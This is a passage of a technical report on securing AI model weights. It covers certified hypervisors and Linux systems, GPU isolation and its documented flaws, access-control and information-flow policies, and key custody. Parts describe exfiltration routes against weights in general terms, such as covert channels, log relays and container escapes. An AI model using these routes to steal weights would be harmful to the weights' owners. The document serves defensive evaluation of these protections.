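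The match with the profiles' assumptions is imperfect. The operating-system profile deals with brief physical access, and NIAP lists third-party software as a threat to hypervisors. But the count also leaves out attacks in other categories that depend on assumptions, such as those that exploit wrong configuration, since one of NIAP's objectives for the environment is that administrators configure the system correctly. RAND also warned that insiders can use vectors from many categories.

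A count of methods doesn't show how often attackers use them. RAND's experts also scored how likely a single operation using each vector was to succeed, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The table gives some of their scores beside the assumption meant to exclude each attack. The last row shows an attack on software that a certified product might contain, for comparison. A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about or hasn't fixed.

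| Attack vector | Relevant assumptions | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing someone inside | A.PROPER_ADMIN, A.TRUSTED_ADMIN | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | A.PROPER_ADMIN, A.TRUSTED_ADMIN | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Compromising equipment or services the company uses | A.PLATFORM, A.PLATFORM_INTEGRITY | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Planting a portable device | A.PHYSICAL | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
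| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | A.PHYSICAL | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Finding and using an individual zero-day | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The assumptions exclude few realistic attacks by an amateur or a lone professional, who would rarely manage to bribe an administrator or tamper with a shipment. At OC3, however, bribery and compromised equipment score 4, the same as a zero-day, so an attacker who finds the certified hypervisor too hard to break has alternatives that are about as promising.

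These scores need some caution. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and a guarded data centre should do better. Their opinions also varied most on physical, human and supply-chain attacks, which the profiles exclude by assumption. The experts agreed, however, that insiders were a serious risk. RAND left insiders out of SL2 but called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Measures against insiders start at SL3, so if a profile assumes that every administrator is trustworthy, the company must supply an essential part of SL3 itself.

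Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better, with similar results. They listed 44 vectors, 20 of them in the human, physical and supply-chain categories. The experts in that study were most concerned about human intelligence gathering, partly because an employee can give away an idea in conversation. Nobody can leak terabytes of weights that way, so the experts' ranking doesn't apply directly to them.

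An attacker may also get around the assumption that administrators can be trusted, and steal the weights even if every administrator is honest and well trained. RAND's experts gave social engineering, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password, a 3 for amateurs and a 5 from OC3 upwards. If the trick works on an administrator, the attacker has a valid login, and the hypervisor will carry out the attacker's commands as designed.

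### When another control can meet an assumption

The usual defence of assumptions is that other controls can make them true. Common Criteria gives the example of an operating system that assumes limited network access, which the customer can provide by buying an evaluated firewall and configuring it correctly. Similarly, a company with a well-guarded server room can reasonably rely on A.PHYSICAL. A laboratory that evaluates software can't inspect every building where customers will install it, and a product claiming to protect itself against everything would be hard to build and even harder to test.

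The defence depends on someone checking the control. Nobody has to show the certification body that the server room is secure, and the certificate is the same whether or not it is. The company therefore needs its own evidence. For premises, it can get some by having specialists try to break into the facility, a test that RAND includes in SL3.

A control may also exist but be too weak for the attacker. Common Criteria suggests that a customer could write penalties for malicious behaviour into administrators' contracts to keep them honest. This could deter an employee tempted by a competitor's money, but it would do much less against someone whose family an intelligence service has threatened, or against an agent who took the job to steal the weights.

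It is often better to reduce how much a company has to trust its staff. At SL3, RAND calls for fewer people with access to the weights, approval by several people for sensitive actions, and software interfaces that make copying difficult. The company then only has to assume that enough administrators will not conspire, rather than that every one of them is honest. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

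For some assumptions, the customer has no suitable control to buy. Under Common Criteria, a third-party component that the laboratory cannot evaluate because the necessary evidence is unavailable is treated as part of the environment, with an objective that it works as intended. A hypervisor vendor without access to the design of a GPU's firmware could use this rule. But a customer is unlikely to get evidence that the vendor and the laboratory couldn't. The customer can install updates, watch for published flaws and confine the device, but none of this establishes that the firmware works as intended.

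A second certificate may not support the first one's assumptions either. Red Hat's certificate and a certificate under the virtualization profile both depend on honest administrators, so using both products gives a company no support for that assumption. A platform certificate could partly support A.PLATFORM, but platform profiles have their own assumptions.

A company can't make up for a weak assumption by choosing a hypervisor that a laboratory has tested more thoroughly. RAND found that investment against one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another, because each can be an independent route to the weights. More testing makes a zero-day in the hypervisor less likely, but an administrator with permission to make a checkpoint of the guest doesn't need a zero-day. To stop that administrator, the company has to restrict the permission or keep the guest's memory unreadable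 from outside. RAND recommends confidential computing at SL4 to keep the memory unreadable, which moves much of the trust from the administrators to the processor manufacturers.

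## Isolation functions and how they are tested

When a company runs two models on one server, each in its own virtual machine, the safety of the weights depends on the isolation between the virtual machines. NIAP's virtualization profile divides isolation into separate functional requirements and sets out how the laboratory should evaluate each. The laboratory reads the vendor's description of how the product meets the requirement, checks the administrator's manual, and tests the product. For several isolation requirements, however, NIAP prescribes no test, and the laboratory relies mainly on the vendor's description.

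### Data passing between guests

The requirement for separating virtual machines (guests), FDP_VMS_EXT.1, is mandatory. The vendor must list every mechanism guests can use to exchange data, such as a virtual network, a shared device or copy and paste. Sharing must be off by default, and administrators must be able to switch it on and off. No guest may read another guest's data by a route that isn't on the list.

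Hypervisors keep guests' main memory apart mostly with page tables, which translate each address a guest uses into a physical location. The hypervisor maps two guests to the same location only if they are meant to share it. Modern processors do this translation in hardware, and NIAP requires vendors to use that hardware support where it reduces the amount of hypervisor code.

The evaluator tests each listed mechanism in turn. Two guests must be unable to communicate through it with default settings or when only one of them has it enabled, and they must be able to communicate when both have it enabled. Finally, the evaluator switches the mechanism on and off for the second guest and checks the result each time.

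These steps show that the switches work, but not that there is no unlisted route, which somebody stealing weights from a neighbouring guest would look for. No finite set of tests could prove that no such route exists, so NIAP reasonably asks for an explanation instead. For this part of the requirement, customers are therefore relying on a vendor's argument that an evaluator found convincing.

### Access to physical devices

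FDP_PPR_EXT.1, also mandatory, covers which guests may use which hardware. The vendor states which devices an administrator can grant to a guest, which are closed to all guests, and which are open to all guests. For each device an administrator can grant, the evaluator gives a guest access and confirms that the guest can use the device, then removes access and confirms that the guest no longer can. The evaluator also tries to reach each closed device from a guest.

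The hypervisor must log when a guest gains or fails to gain access to a device under the administrator's policy. On an AI host, the log shows the owner which guest held which GPU. NIAP does not require an entry each time the guest uses the device, so the log won't show what the guest did with it.

FDP_HBI_EXT.1 applies when a guest has direct access to a device, meaning that it can read or write the device's memory without the hypervisor checking every transaction. The hypervisor then has to use hardware to constrain the guest. For a GPU, the main mechanism is the IOMMU, which works as follows:

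1. The driver in the guest tells the GPU to fetch a block of weights from a certain address in main memory.
2. The GPU sends a read request for that address over the PCIe link.
3. The IOMMU looks up the address in a table that the hypervisor has prepared for this GPU.
4. If the address belongs to the guest, the IOMMU translates it to the real location and lets the request through. Otherwise, it blocks the request.

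The hypervisor must use the server's IOMMU hardware to prevent a malicious guest from using its GPU to copy another guest's main memory. NIAP prescribes no test for this requirement. The evaluator checks the vendor's evidence that the hypervisor uses the IOMMU, and checks that the manual explains how to enable it. The manual matters because an administrator can often switch the IOMMU off in the server's firmware settings.

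The wording is also awkward. The vendor may choose to constrain access to "all devices", or to all devices except those that guests may access. An assigned GPU would be listed as an exception, which seems to exempt the device that needs constraining. NIAP's accompanying note clarifies the intention by requiring hardware isolation whenever a guest has direct access, but a buyer should check which devices the vendor has listed.

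### Reused memory and storage

When a guest shuts down, the hypervisor can give its memory to another guest. FDP_RIP_EXT.1 requires the hypervisor to clear that physical memory first. Otherwise, the new guest could search it for parts of the weights that the old guest had in its page cache. Hypervisors usually clear memory by overwriting each page with zeros. The requirement is mandatory, but again NIAP prescribes no test. The vendor documents when and how the clearing happens, and any cases where it doesn't.

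FDP_RIP_EXT.2 is the equivalent requirement for disk storage, and clearing storage only when the old guest releases it does not satisfy it. This requirement does have a test. The evaluator fills more than half of a disk with a file of non-zero data, deletes the file without clearing it, and creates a virtual disk at least as large as the file. The disk is too small to hold both separately, so the virtual disk must reuse some of the file's old space. The evaluator then scans the virtual disk from outside the guest, and everything except the file system's metadata must be zero.

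Main memory could be tested in a similar way. One guest could fill its memory with a known pattern and shut down, and a second guest could then search for the pattern. NIAP doesn't explain why only the disk requirement has such a test.

### Attacks on the hypervisor

FPT_VIV_EXT.1 is the mandatory requirement that covers escapes. Software in a guest must not be able to disrupt other guests, the hypervisor or the platform. It also must not be able to call platform code that runs at or above the hypervisor's privilege level without the hypervisor's involvement. A guest may crash its own operating system, but a product fails if the guest can crash the whole server or break out of its simulated hardware.

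The processor enforces much of this isolation. When a guest attempts a privileged operation, the processor can stop it and pass control to the hypervisor. NIAP's note gives the example of system management mode, in which firmware on Intel and AMD processors runs with more privilege than the hypervisor. A guest may trigger only a simulated entry into this mode.

This requirement has no prescribed test either. The evaluator checks the vendor's explanation of how the product prevents escapes, which may be in a confidential annex. A customer may therefore have neither a dedicated test result nor a public explanation. The laboratory does, however, also do a general search for known flaws.

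NIAP requires tests of some interfaces that an attacker might use to escape. A hypercall is a request from a guest to the hypervisor, for example to learn the time, and the guest chooses its parameters. FPT_HCL_EXT.1, which is mandatory, requires the hypervisor to check these parameters before acting on them. The evaluator makes each documented hypercall with an invalid parameter. The product passes if the guest receives an error, and fails if the hypervisor crashes or silently accepts the request. FPT_VDP_EXT.1 is a similar mandatory requirement for simulated devices such as disks and network cards, and the evaluator tries at least one illegal value on each interface.

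Testing an interface with one invalid value will reveal if it has no checks at all, but is unlikely to find a flaw that depends on a rare combination of values or on the order of requests. NIAP does not expect evaluators to examine source code for these requirements.

Driver isolation, FPT_DDI_EXT.1, is "strictly optional". A vendor that claims this requirement must keep drivers for physical devices separate from the software that runs the virtual machines and from every other guest. Vendors usually do this by putting the drivers in a service VM and confining their devices with the IOMMU. If the vendor relies on hardware like the IOMMU, the evaluator checks that the vendor has listed every device that can access memory directly and everything each device can reach. NIAP prescribes no test, even though its note describes third-party drivers as effectively part of the software that runs the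 virtual machines.

Another requirement that is not yet mandatory, FPT_INT_EXT.1, could make weights easier to steal. It covers introspection, in which the hypervisor or a privileged guest inspects another guest for malware. NIAP classes it as an objective requirement and says it will mandate such requirements in the future. Introspection would help a company find an intruder in a guest, but an administrator or attacker who controls it could read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this kind of access, so a profile for AI hosts would have to resolve the conflict.

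### How SUSE confines a guest

SUSE's German certificate is based on a different profile, but the BSI report on it shows how a real product separates guests. QEMU runs in the same Linux process as the guest and allocates all of the guest's memory. The kernel separates this memory from other guests' memory much as it separates the memory of any two programs.

If an attacker escapes from a guest into its QEMU process, the guest's unique AppArmor label still stops that process from accessing other guests' resources. The kernel also uses a Linux feature called control groups to restrict each guest's QEMU process to a whitelist of device files. Linux programs reach hardware through device files, so the process can't open a device that isn't on its list.

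Suppose guests A and B each have their own GPU. If an attacker takes over A's QEMU process and tries to open the device file for B's GPU, the whitelist blocks the attempt. Only administrators can change the AppArmor labels, whereas a file's owner can change its ordinary permissions.

Both protections depend on the kernel, so they fail if the attacker can take it over. They also control only who may open a device, not what happens inside it. If A and B legitimately share one GPU, neither the label nor the whitelist can stop A from reading B's data in the GPU's memory.

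SUSE ran dedicated tests of KVM and AppArmor. The laboratory repeated SUSE's main automated test suite and added functional tests, mostly of cryptography, logins and individual commands. Its penetration testing of virtual machines was more ambitious. The evaluators used fuzzing, varying the instructions that a guest executes to see whether they could make the hypervisor fail. This can find errors that a single invalid parameter would miss. The evaluators found none, but BSI notes that the KVM tests were tailored to Intel processors, so there is less evidence for the AMD and ARM machines on the same certificate.

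### Giving a GPU to a virtual machine

With direct assignment, or passthrough, one guest gets a whole GPU and runs its driver. On the host, a small stub driver claims the GPU, which hides it from the host's operating system and keeps it available for a guest (NVIDIA, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI Operations Guide*). NVIDIA advises against installing the full GPU driver on the host, because that driver could claim the GPU and make it unavailable to guests.

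Because the GPU driver runs in the guest, passthrough also does for the GPU much of what the optional driver-isolation requirement is meant to do. It does not cover drivers for the host's own disks and network cards.

A virtual GPU (vGPU) lets several guests share one physical GPU. NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager runs on the host and gives each guest what looks like its own GPU. It assigns each guest a share of the physical GPU's memory and usually lets the guests take turns on its processors. The manager therefore has to keep the guests' data apart, and a flaw in it can affect all of them.

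Hardware partitioning, which NVIDIA calls Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), divides a GPU into as many as seven partitions. Each partition has its own processing units and memory, so the separation depends less on software, although software still creates and changes the partitions. An operator can assign partitions to containers or, with vGPU software, to virtual machines.

A very large model needs several whole GPUs, so its owner would normally choose passthrough. Sharing a GPU makes more sense for small models. NVIDIA does not support MIG's hardware partitions in its Secure AI configuration, which encrypts data on its way to the GPU.

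### Which requirements reach GPU memory

NIAP wrote its requirements mainly about processors, main memory, disks and networks. The table shows how far each requirement extends to a GPU's own memory. The last column is an interpretation, since the profile has no rules specifically for accelerators.

| Requirement | Status | Prescribed test | Reach into GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDP_VMS_EXT.1, separation of guests | Mandatory | Listed sharing mechanisms | Yes, by its wording |
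| FDP_PPR_EXT.1, control of devices | Mandatory | Access granted and refused | The GPU as a whole |
| FDP_HBI_EXT.1, hardware isolation | Mandatory | None | Access to the GPU from outside, but not divisions within it |
| FDP_RIP_EXT.1, clearing memory | Mandatory | None | Probably not |
| FDP_RIP_EXT.2, clearing disks | Mandatory | Scan of reused space | No |
| FPT_VIV_EXT.1, protecting the hypervisor | Mandatory | None | Disruption of the GPU, but not reading its memory |
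| FPT_HCL_EXT.1, hypercall checks | Mandatory | An invalid parameter for each call | Only if a shared GPU uses hypercalls |
| FPT_DDI_EXT.1, driver isolation | Optional | None | No |

The rule on separating guests has the broadest wording, because it prohibits one guest from reading another's data wherever that data is. But NIAP counts shared physical devices as possible mechanisms for exchanging data, so the rule's effect on a shared GPU depends on whether the vendor lists the GPU as such a mechanism. If the vendor lists it, the evaluator tests whether an administrator can switch the sharing on and off, and data may pass through the GPU while sharing is on. If the vendor doesn't list it, a leak through the GPU violates the requirement, but the prescribed test doesn't check for one.

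The IOMMU checks a GPU's requests to main memory, but it doesn't control how the GPU divides its own memory or check data that GPUs exchange directly over their own links. If two guests each have four of a server's eight GPUs, their separation also depends on the configuration of the switches between the GPUs.

The profile's omissions matter most for clearing memory. A guest with a passed-through GPU might shut down while the weights are still in the GPU's memory, and an administrator might then assign the GPU to another customer's guest. The rule on clearing memory applies to "physical memory", which could include the GPU's. But NIAP's note limits the rule to memory for general use by the guest's operating system, and the profile's definition of platform resources lists memory and devices separately. A vendor could reasonably conclude that the rule covers only main memory.

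The hypervisor also has no simple way to clear the GPU's memory itself, because it has no full GPU driver. It can only reset the GPU and rely on the GPU's hardware and firmware to erase the data. According to NVIDIA, if the guest's driver shuts down in its Secure AI configuration, the keys for the driver's protected session with the GPU are lost, and the GPU will not start a new session until a reset has scrubbed it. An owner of weights would want this behaviour, but this is NVIDIA's account of its own product in one configuration, and a hypervisor's certificate doesn't confirm it.

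A laboratory could adapt the disk test to GPU memory. It would fill the memory from one guest, assign the GPU to a second guest, and scan for the old data with a driver that doesn't clear memory first. An operator can run the same test on its own servers without waiting for a new profile.

### Leftover data in GPUs

Leftover GPU data has already caused a documented leak. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), from the US security company Trail of Bits, describes a flaw in the local memory of some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. Local memory is a small, fast store for data that a GPU program is currently working on. The affected GPUs did not clear it between programs, so an attacker's program could read what another user's program had left there.

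A paper on the same attack, also titled *LeftoverLocals*, gives measurements for an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer graphics card. Each run of a GPU program leaked about 5.5 megabytes. When the card was running a seven-billion-parameter language model, that added up to 181 megabytes per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision. The demonstration did not recover weights, although local memory can contain pieces of them during a calculation.

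The flaw also affected data-centre hardware. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), an entry in the flaw database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists AMD's Instinct MI300X accelerator among the vulnerable products. As a fix, AMD's bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks* announced a new operating mode that clears registers between processes and stops operators from running several programs on one GPU at once.

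The requirement on clearing memory comes closest to covering the leak, though it probably doesn't apply to GPUs. The leak would violate the rule on separating guests if the attacker and victim were in different guests sharing a GPU, but it would violate nothing in the profile if they were two programs in the same guest. The Red Hat, SUSE and DRIVE OS certificates don't cover a data-centre GPU's local memory. Even the adapted disk test would miss the leak, because it would scan the main GPU memory, which is separate from local memory.

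### Escapes from GPU containers

Containers have had more serious failures. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives a container the access it needs to the GPU and its driver files as the container starts. Part of the toolkit runs on the host with high privileges. GCVE (2025), a public database of security flaws, records a flaw in this part, CVE-2025-23266, published on 17 July 2025. An attacker could use the flaw to run any code with elevated permissions. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) rates its severity at 9.0 out of 10.

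The privileged part of the toolkit accepted settings from the container's own image, according to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk*. An attacker could prepare an image whose settings made a privileged process on the host load the attacker's code. Anyone able to start a container from such an image could take over the host and read the weights in every other container on it. The security company Wiz estimated that 37 percent of cloud environments were vulnerable. A US government assessment in the GCVE record, dated the day after publication, lists no known exploitation.

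NVIDIA fixed the flaw, but the toolkit had another in 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates it to 1 July and rates its severity 8.5. An attacker could change something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. A successful attack could again lead to code execution and higher privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as vulnerable and 1.19.1 as fixed, and Red Hat supplies the fixed version with Enterprise Linux 9 and 10.

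Both flaws would have violated FPT_VIV_EXT.1, the rule against escapes, if the containers had been virtual machines. But NIAP's profile doesn't cover containers, so neither flaw violated a requirement. The Red Hat and SUSE certificates didn't cover the toolkit either. Red Hat's excludes container functions, even though the company ships the toolkit for the same major version of its system, and SUSE's includes no claim that containers are isolated.

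An operator can limit the damage from a container escape by running the toolkit inside a guest with a passed-through GPU. The attacker would still have to break through the hypervisor to reach other guests.

### Flaws in shared GPUs and their drivers

Software for sharing GPUs has had flaws that directly affect the separation of guests. GCVE (2025) records one from August 2025, CVE-2025-23290, in which a guest could read GPU-wide measurements influenced by other guests' work. This would violate the rule on separating guests if the vendor had not listed the GPU as a sharing mechanism. Such measurements seem unlikely to reveal a model's weights, but they might show when another guest was busy.

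Two flaws in the Virtual GPU Manager from May 2026 are more worrying. The first, CVE-2026-24201, could let an attacker make the manager access memory out of bounds, which might disclose or alter data (GCVE, 2026). The second, CVE-2026-24200, could let an attacker run code, according to a notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre. If a guest can trigger the first flaw with an invalid request, it breaks the rule on checking requests to simulated devices, FPT_VDP_EXT.1. If a guest can use the second to run code on the host, it breaks the rule against escapes.

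Hardware partitioning had a flaw the same month. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24197* (2026), NVIDIA's Linux driver set up part of the GPU's memory system insecurely, so changing the MIG partitions could corrupt data or make the GPU hang. The severity was 6.5, and the record lists no effect on confidentiality. If the partitions belonged to different guests, this would violate the part of FPT_VIV_EXT.1 that protects guests from disruption. The flaw also shows that MIG's separation depends on the driver configuring it correctly as well as on the hardware.

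Neither Linux certificate covers the Virtual GPU Manager. MITRE lists Red Hat's version of KVM among the affected platforms, but Red Hat's certificate excludes virtualization. SUSE is not on that list, and its certified configuration does not include the manager. Under NIAP's boundary rule, a vendor that shipped the manager as part of its hypervisor would arguably have to include it in the evaluation.

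Ordinary GPU drivers can fail in the same way. Another GCVE record, from May 2026, describes a flaw in NVIDIA's Linux driver that could let it use memory after releasing it. The possible results included privilege escalation, data disclosure and code execution. If the driver runs in the host's kernel, driver isolation is the requirement that would limit the damage, but NIAP leaves it optional.

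## Access control and encryption for model weights

Isolation protects a model's weights from other guests on the same server. Inside the guest that runs the model, some programs have to read the weights, but others, such as monitoring tools, don't need to. An access-control policy specifies which programs and people may do what, and Common Criteria has standard requirements for writing and enforcing one.

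### Access control on certified Linux systems

The most familiar kind is discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file decides who else may use it. On SUSE's system, as BSI describes it, each file has separate read, write and execute permissions for its owner, the owner's group and everyone else, and an access control list can add individual users. An operator can run the serving program under a separate account and let only that account read the weights. But the owner can change the permissions at any time. If the account that runs a training job owns the weights the job produces, an attacker who takes over the job can give every account on the server access to the file.

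Labels that only administrators can set, such as SUSE's AppArmor labels, avoid this problem. But SUSE's certificate covers them only for virtual machines and their resources, not for two ordinary programs in one guest.

Red Hat's certificate has just one requirement on protecting user data, FDP_ACF_EXT.1. In Nickel's wording, the system must have access controls that "can prohibit" unprivileged users from accessing other users' files. The operator still has to set the permissions on the weight files.

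Authentication requirements support these rules by establishing who is requesting access. Red Hat's system must be able to lock an account after repeated wrong passwords, but administrators can set the limit anywhere from 0 to 65,535, and 0 disables locking. A serving program doesn't normally log in. The system starts it under an account that an administrator chose, so anyone who can change that setting can give another program the same access.

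Red Hat's requirements distinguish two roles, administrator and user, and only administrators may change settings such as the firewall and the audit rules. The audit requirement, FAU_GEN.1, requires the system to log successful and failed attempts to access files, the use of special privileges and the loading of kernel modules. Each log entry includes the time, the type of event, the identity responsible and the outcome. The log helps to investigate a theft, but a serving program opens the weight file every time it starts, so the entry for a theft through that program may look the same as the entries for normal starts.

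### A worked policy for weights

Common Criteria has two families of general access-control requirements. FDP_ACC specifies which subjects (active programs or users), objects and operations a policy covers. FDP_ACF specifies the attributes the system checks and the rules it applies to them. Both are templates that a vendor of a system for AI hosts could fill in.

**FDP_ACC.1.** The system enforces the weight policy on these subjects, objects and operations:

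- Subjects: serving processes, training jobs, backup agents and administrators' sessions.
- Objects: encrypted weight files, buffers of decrypted weights in main memory, and keys.
- Operations: reading, writing and deleting files, reading and writing buffers, encrypting or decrypting with a key, and reading the key itself.

**FDP_ACF.1.** Each subject has a role, and each serving process or training job also has a model name. Each object has a model name, and the system records which process created each buffer. The system applies these rules:

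1. A serving process or training job may read a weight file with the same model name. A backup agent may read any weight file.
2. A training job may write a weight file with the same model name.
3. A serving process may decrypt with a key that has the same model name. A training job may also encrypt with it.
4. A serving process or training job may read and write the buffers it created.
5. An administrator may delete any weight file.
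6. No subject may read a key. No administrator may use a key or read a decrypted buffer, whatever the other rules allow.

The system refuses everything else, which gives the following permissions:

| Subject | Encrypted weight file | Decrypted buffer | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving process | Read, own model | Read and write, own buffer | Decrypt, own model |
| Training job | Read and write, own model | Read and write, own buffer | Encrypt and decrypt, own model |
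| Backup agent | Read, all models | None | None |
| Administrator | Delete, all models | None | None |

A laboratory can test every cell of this table, including those that deny access. For instance, it could start a serving process for one model and have that process request another model's file.

Rule 3 requires a component that decrypts data for a process without giving the process the key. An attacker who takes over a serving process can therefore decrypt weights only while controlling it. With the key, the attacker could steal a backup months later and decrypt it elsewhere.

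The rules are only as reliable as the attributes. If administrators can give their own sessions the role of serving process, rule 6 is useless. The vendor therefore also needs FMT_MSA.1, which limits who may change attributes, and FMT_MSA.3, which covers their initial values for new objects. A new weight file without a model name should be unreadable until someone assigns one.

### What a permitted process can do with the weights

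If an attacker exploits a flaw in the serving program, the attacker's code runs inside the serving process, with that process's role and model name. The code can then read the weight file, decrypt it into a buffer and send the contents to a server abroad. Every access complies with the six rules, because a process that may read the weights can also send them out. The attacker could use Red Hat's certified SSH program for the transfer. That program has to change its encryption keys at least once per gigabyte, but it has no limit on the total amount of data it sends.

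A rule against opening network connections would stop the simplest version of this attack. The attacker could instead write the weights to a log file, which another program then collects and sends to a monitoring service, without either program breaking an access rule.

Information-flow requirements address such relays. FDP_IFC specifies the subjects, the information and the operations that move it, and FDP_IFF specifies the rules for permitted flows. In a strict version, a process that reads weights takes on their label, and so does anything it writes. The log file in the example would take on the label, as would the log collector on reading it, and the system would then block the collector from sending anything to an unlabelled destination.

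Applied strictly, this would also stop the model from working as a service, because every answer is computed from the weights and would carry their label. FDP_IFF.1 allows a policy to make exceptions, so the operator could route all answers through a separate gateway, which checks that each one is text of a reasonable length and removes the label. The gateway is a much smaller program than the serving software and easier to examine. An attacker could still encode pieces of the weights as text, so operators also limit how much data can leave.

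Higher components of FDP_IFF deal with covert channels, which are routes that nobody designed for communication. For example, a compromised serving process might send data by delaying some of its answers. FDP_IFF.3 limits the capacity of such channels, FDP_IFF.4 and FDP_IFF.5 eliminate some or all of them, and FDP_IFF.6 requires monitoring. A channel that carries 1,000 bits per second would need about 250 years to leak a terabyte of weights, but it could leak a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second. A capacity limit that protects the weights therefore does little to protect the key, which is another reason to keep the key out of the serving process.

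Red Hat's certificate contains no information-flow requirements. SUSE's covers a packet filter, which controls network flows by inspecting each packet's headers. An operator can use it to block all outgoing traffic except to a few addresses, which would stop the direct transfer to a server abroad. But headers contain addresses and port numbers, so the filter can't distinguish a model's answer from a piece of the weights if both go to an approved address.

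### The superuser problem

Nickel's rule on other users' files restricts only unprivileged users, as does its rule against modifying the kernel, drivers and security logs. Neither applies to root, the Linux superuser account, which can normally also read the memory of running programs. To certify rule 6 of the worked policy on such a system, a vendor would have to explain how the kernel enforces the rule against root when root can replace the kernel.

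One partial remedy is to give fewer people root access. On SUSE's system, administrators can use the sudo command to let another user perform specific management tasks. An operator might be allowed only to restart the serving program. The permitted tasks have to be narrow, because someone who can run an ordinary text editor as root can usually edit any file, including the list of sudo permissions. The system can also restrict root logins to certain terminals, so that administrators have to log in under their own names first.

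A stronger measure is to split the administrator's role. A system administrator could maintain the servers, a security officer could assign labels and permissions, and an auditor could review the logs. A vendor can use the Common Criteria requirement FMT_SMR.2 to prevent one person from holding two of these roles. A thief would then have to corrupt or deceive at least two people.

However, the split is weak on a single Linux host, because a system administrator with root access can probably change the labels and the logs as well. The other two roles need to work on machines that the system administrator doesn't control. Red Hat's system can send its logs to another server, but Nickel lists setting this up as an optional function.

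Small teams also find it hard to keep roles separate. If the security officer is unavailable when the service fails, someone will want an emergency account with full access. Such an account is defensible if using it immediately alerts people who can't switch off the alert, but it still bypasses the policy.

Dual authorisation, which RAND recommends at SL3, applies to single actions. For an export of weights, it could work like this:

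1. An engineer asks to export a model, naming the destination and the reason.
2. A second person, preferably from another team, reviews the request and signs it.
3. A key service on a separate machine checks both signatures. It then encrypts the model's key so that only the named destination can use it.
4. The service records the export in a log that neither person can edit.

The check has to happen outside the host, because root could bypass a check on the host. The usual objection to dual authorisation is that the second person stops reading the requests, which is a serious problem if there are dozens a day. Serving clusters also start and stop copies of a model automatically, so people cannot approve every load. A company would do better to reserve dual authorisation for rare actions such as exports, new destinations and changes to the rules for automatic loading. If rule changes did not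 need a second approval, one administrator could change the rules so that the key service released the weights automatically.

### Who holds the encryption keys

How well encryption at rest protects stored weights depends on where the key is kept. The table applies to an ordinary host, where root can read main memory.

| Where the key is | What the encryption protects | Who can still obtain the weights |
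|---|---|---|
| On the same server, available at startup | A disk removed without the rest of the server | Root, permitted programs, a thief who takes the whole server and can start it |
| In an outside service, which gives it to the kernel at startup | A stolen disk or a switched-off server | Root and permitted programs while the server runs |
| In an outside service, which gives it only to the loading program | Also backups, shared storage and the page cache | The loading program, root while the program runs, whoever controls the service |

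Keeping the encryption keys outside the host prevents storage administrators and anyone who finds a backup from reading the weights. It also gives the company a separate log of every key release and a way to refuse further requests. It doesn't protect a running model from anyone with root access, who can copy the key or the decrypted weights from memory once the program has them.

The key-management service also needs to verify which program is requesting the key, because an administrator with root access could start a program that imitates the serving process. Fortanix (2025), which sells a key-management service, advertises a system that releases keys only after using signed reports from the CPU and GPU to verify the workload. This check, called attestation, is most useful with confidential computing, which prevents an administrator with root access from reading the key after its release.

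Even then, the company has to ask which administrators the design excludes. In one arrangement NVIDIA describes, the infrastructure owner can't reach the running workload, but the tenant still has to trust its own host software and administrators. This would suit a company that rents servers and worries about their owner, but it wouldn't protect against a bribed employee of that company.

Certificates for operating systems cover fairly little of encryption at rest. Nickel's FCS_STO_EXT.1 requires Red Hat's system to be able to encrypt sensitive data and to let applications use that function, but it doesn't require anyone to encrypt the weights. A separate requirement covers destroying keys in main memory, either by overwriting them with zeros or by cutting the memory's power. Destroying every copy of a key makes all files encrypted under it unreadable, and is much quicker than overwriting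 terabytes of old weights.

The laboratory that evaluated SUSE's system added tests of its disk encryption. But BSI notes that, under German law, the vulnerability assessment does not rate the strength of encryption and decryption algorithms. A buyer who wants assurance about the cryptography needs a different kind of validation.

### How FIPS 140-3 validation works

FIPS 140-3 covers cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that perform encryption and related functions. A module can be a chip, a program, firmware or a combination. The vendor first defines the module's boundary, which encloses everything the laboratory will test. Validation does not cover software outside the boundary, even if that software controls when the module is used. The vendor then has to publish a security policy listing the module's versions, algorithms and services (the operations that users can request).

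The module must offer algorithms that NIST and its Canadian partner have approved for government use, such as AES for encryption. Laboratories test each algorithm separately by giving the module inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. The certificates that Nickel lists for Red Hat's cryptography come from this testing. They are evidence that the calculations are right, but don't establish how well a module protects its keys.

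A module must also test itself by checking its code for changes before starting and by running each algorithm on a known input before the algorithm's first use. If the result is wrong, the module enters an error state and stops its cryptographic output. These self-tests catch faulty chips and corrupted software, but they would not detect a design flaw that was already present when the laboratory recorded the correct answers.

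The standard has four levels, and the lowest result in any area determines the module's overall level. The main differences concern physical protection and how the module identifies its operators:

| Level | Physical protection | Identification of operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components | Defined roles, but no authentication required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | Authentication for a role |
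| 3 | Stronger enclosures, and erasure of keys if someone opens a cover | Authentication of the individual |
| 4 | Detection of attempts to break in from any side, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Authentication of the individual by more than one factor |

Software can reach Level 2 at most. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* lists Red Hat's kernel cryptography for Enterprise Linux 9 as certified at Level 1 on 28 July 2026, under certificate 5445. The atsec laboratory also evaluated SUSE's system.

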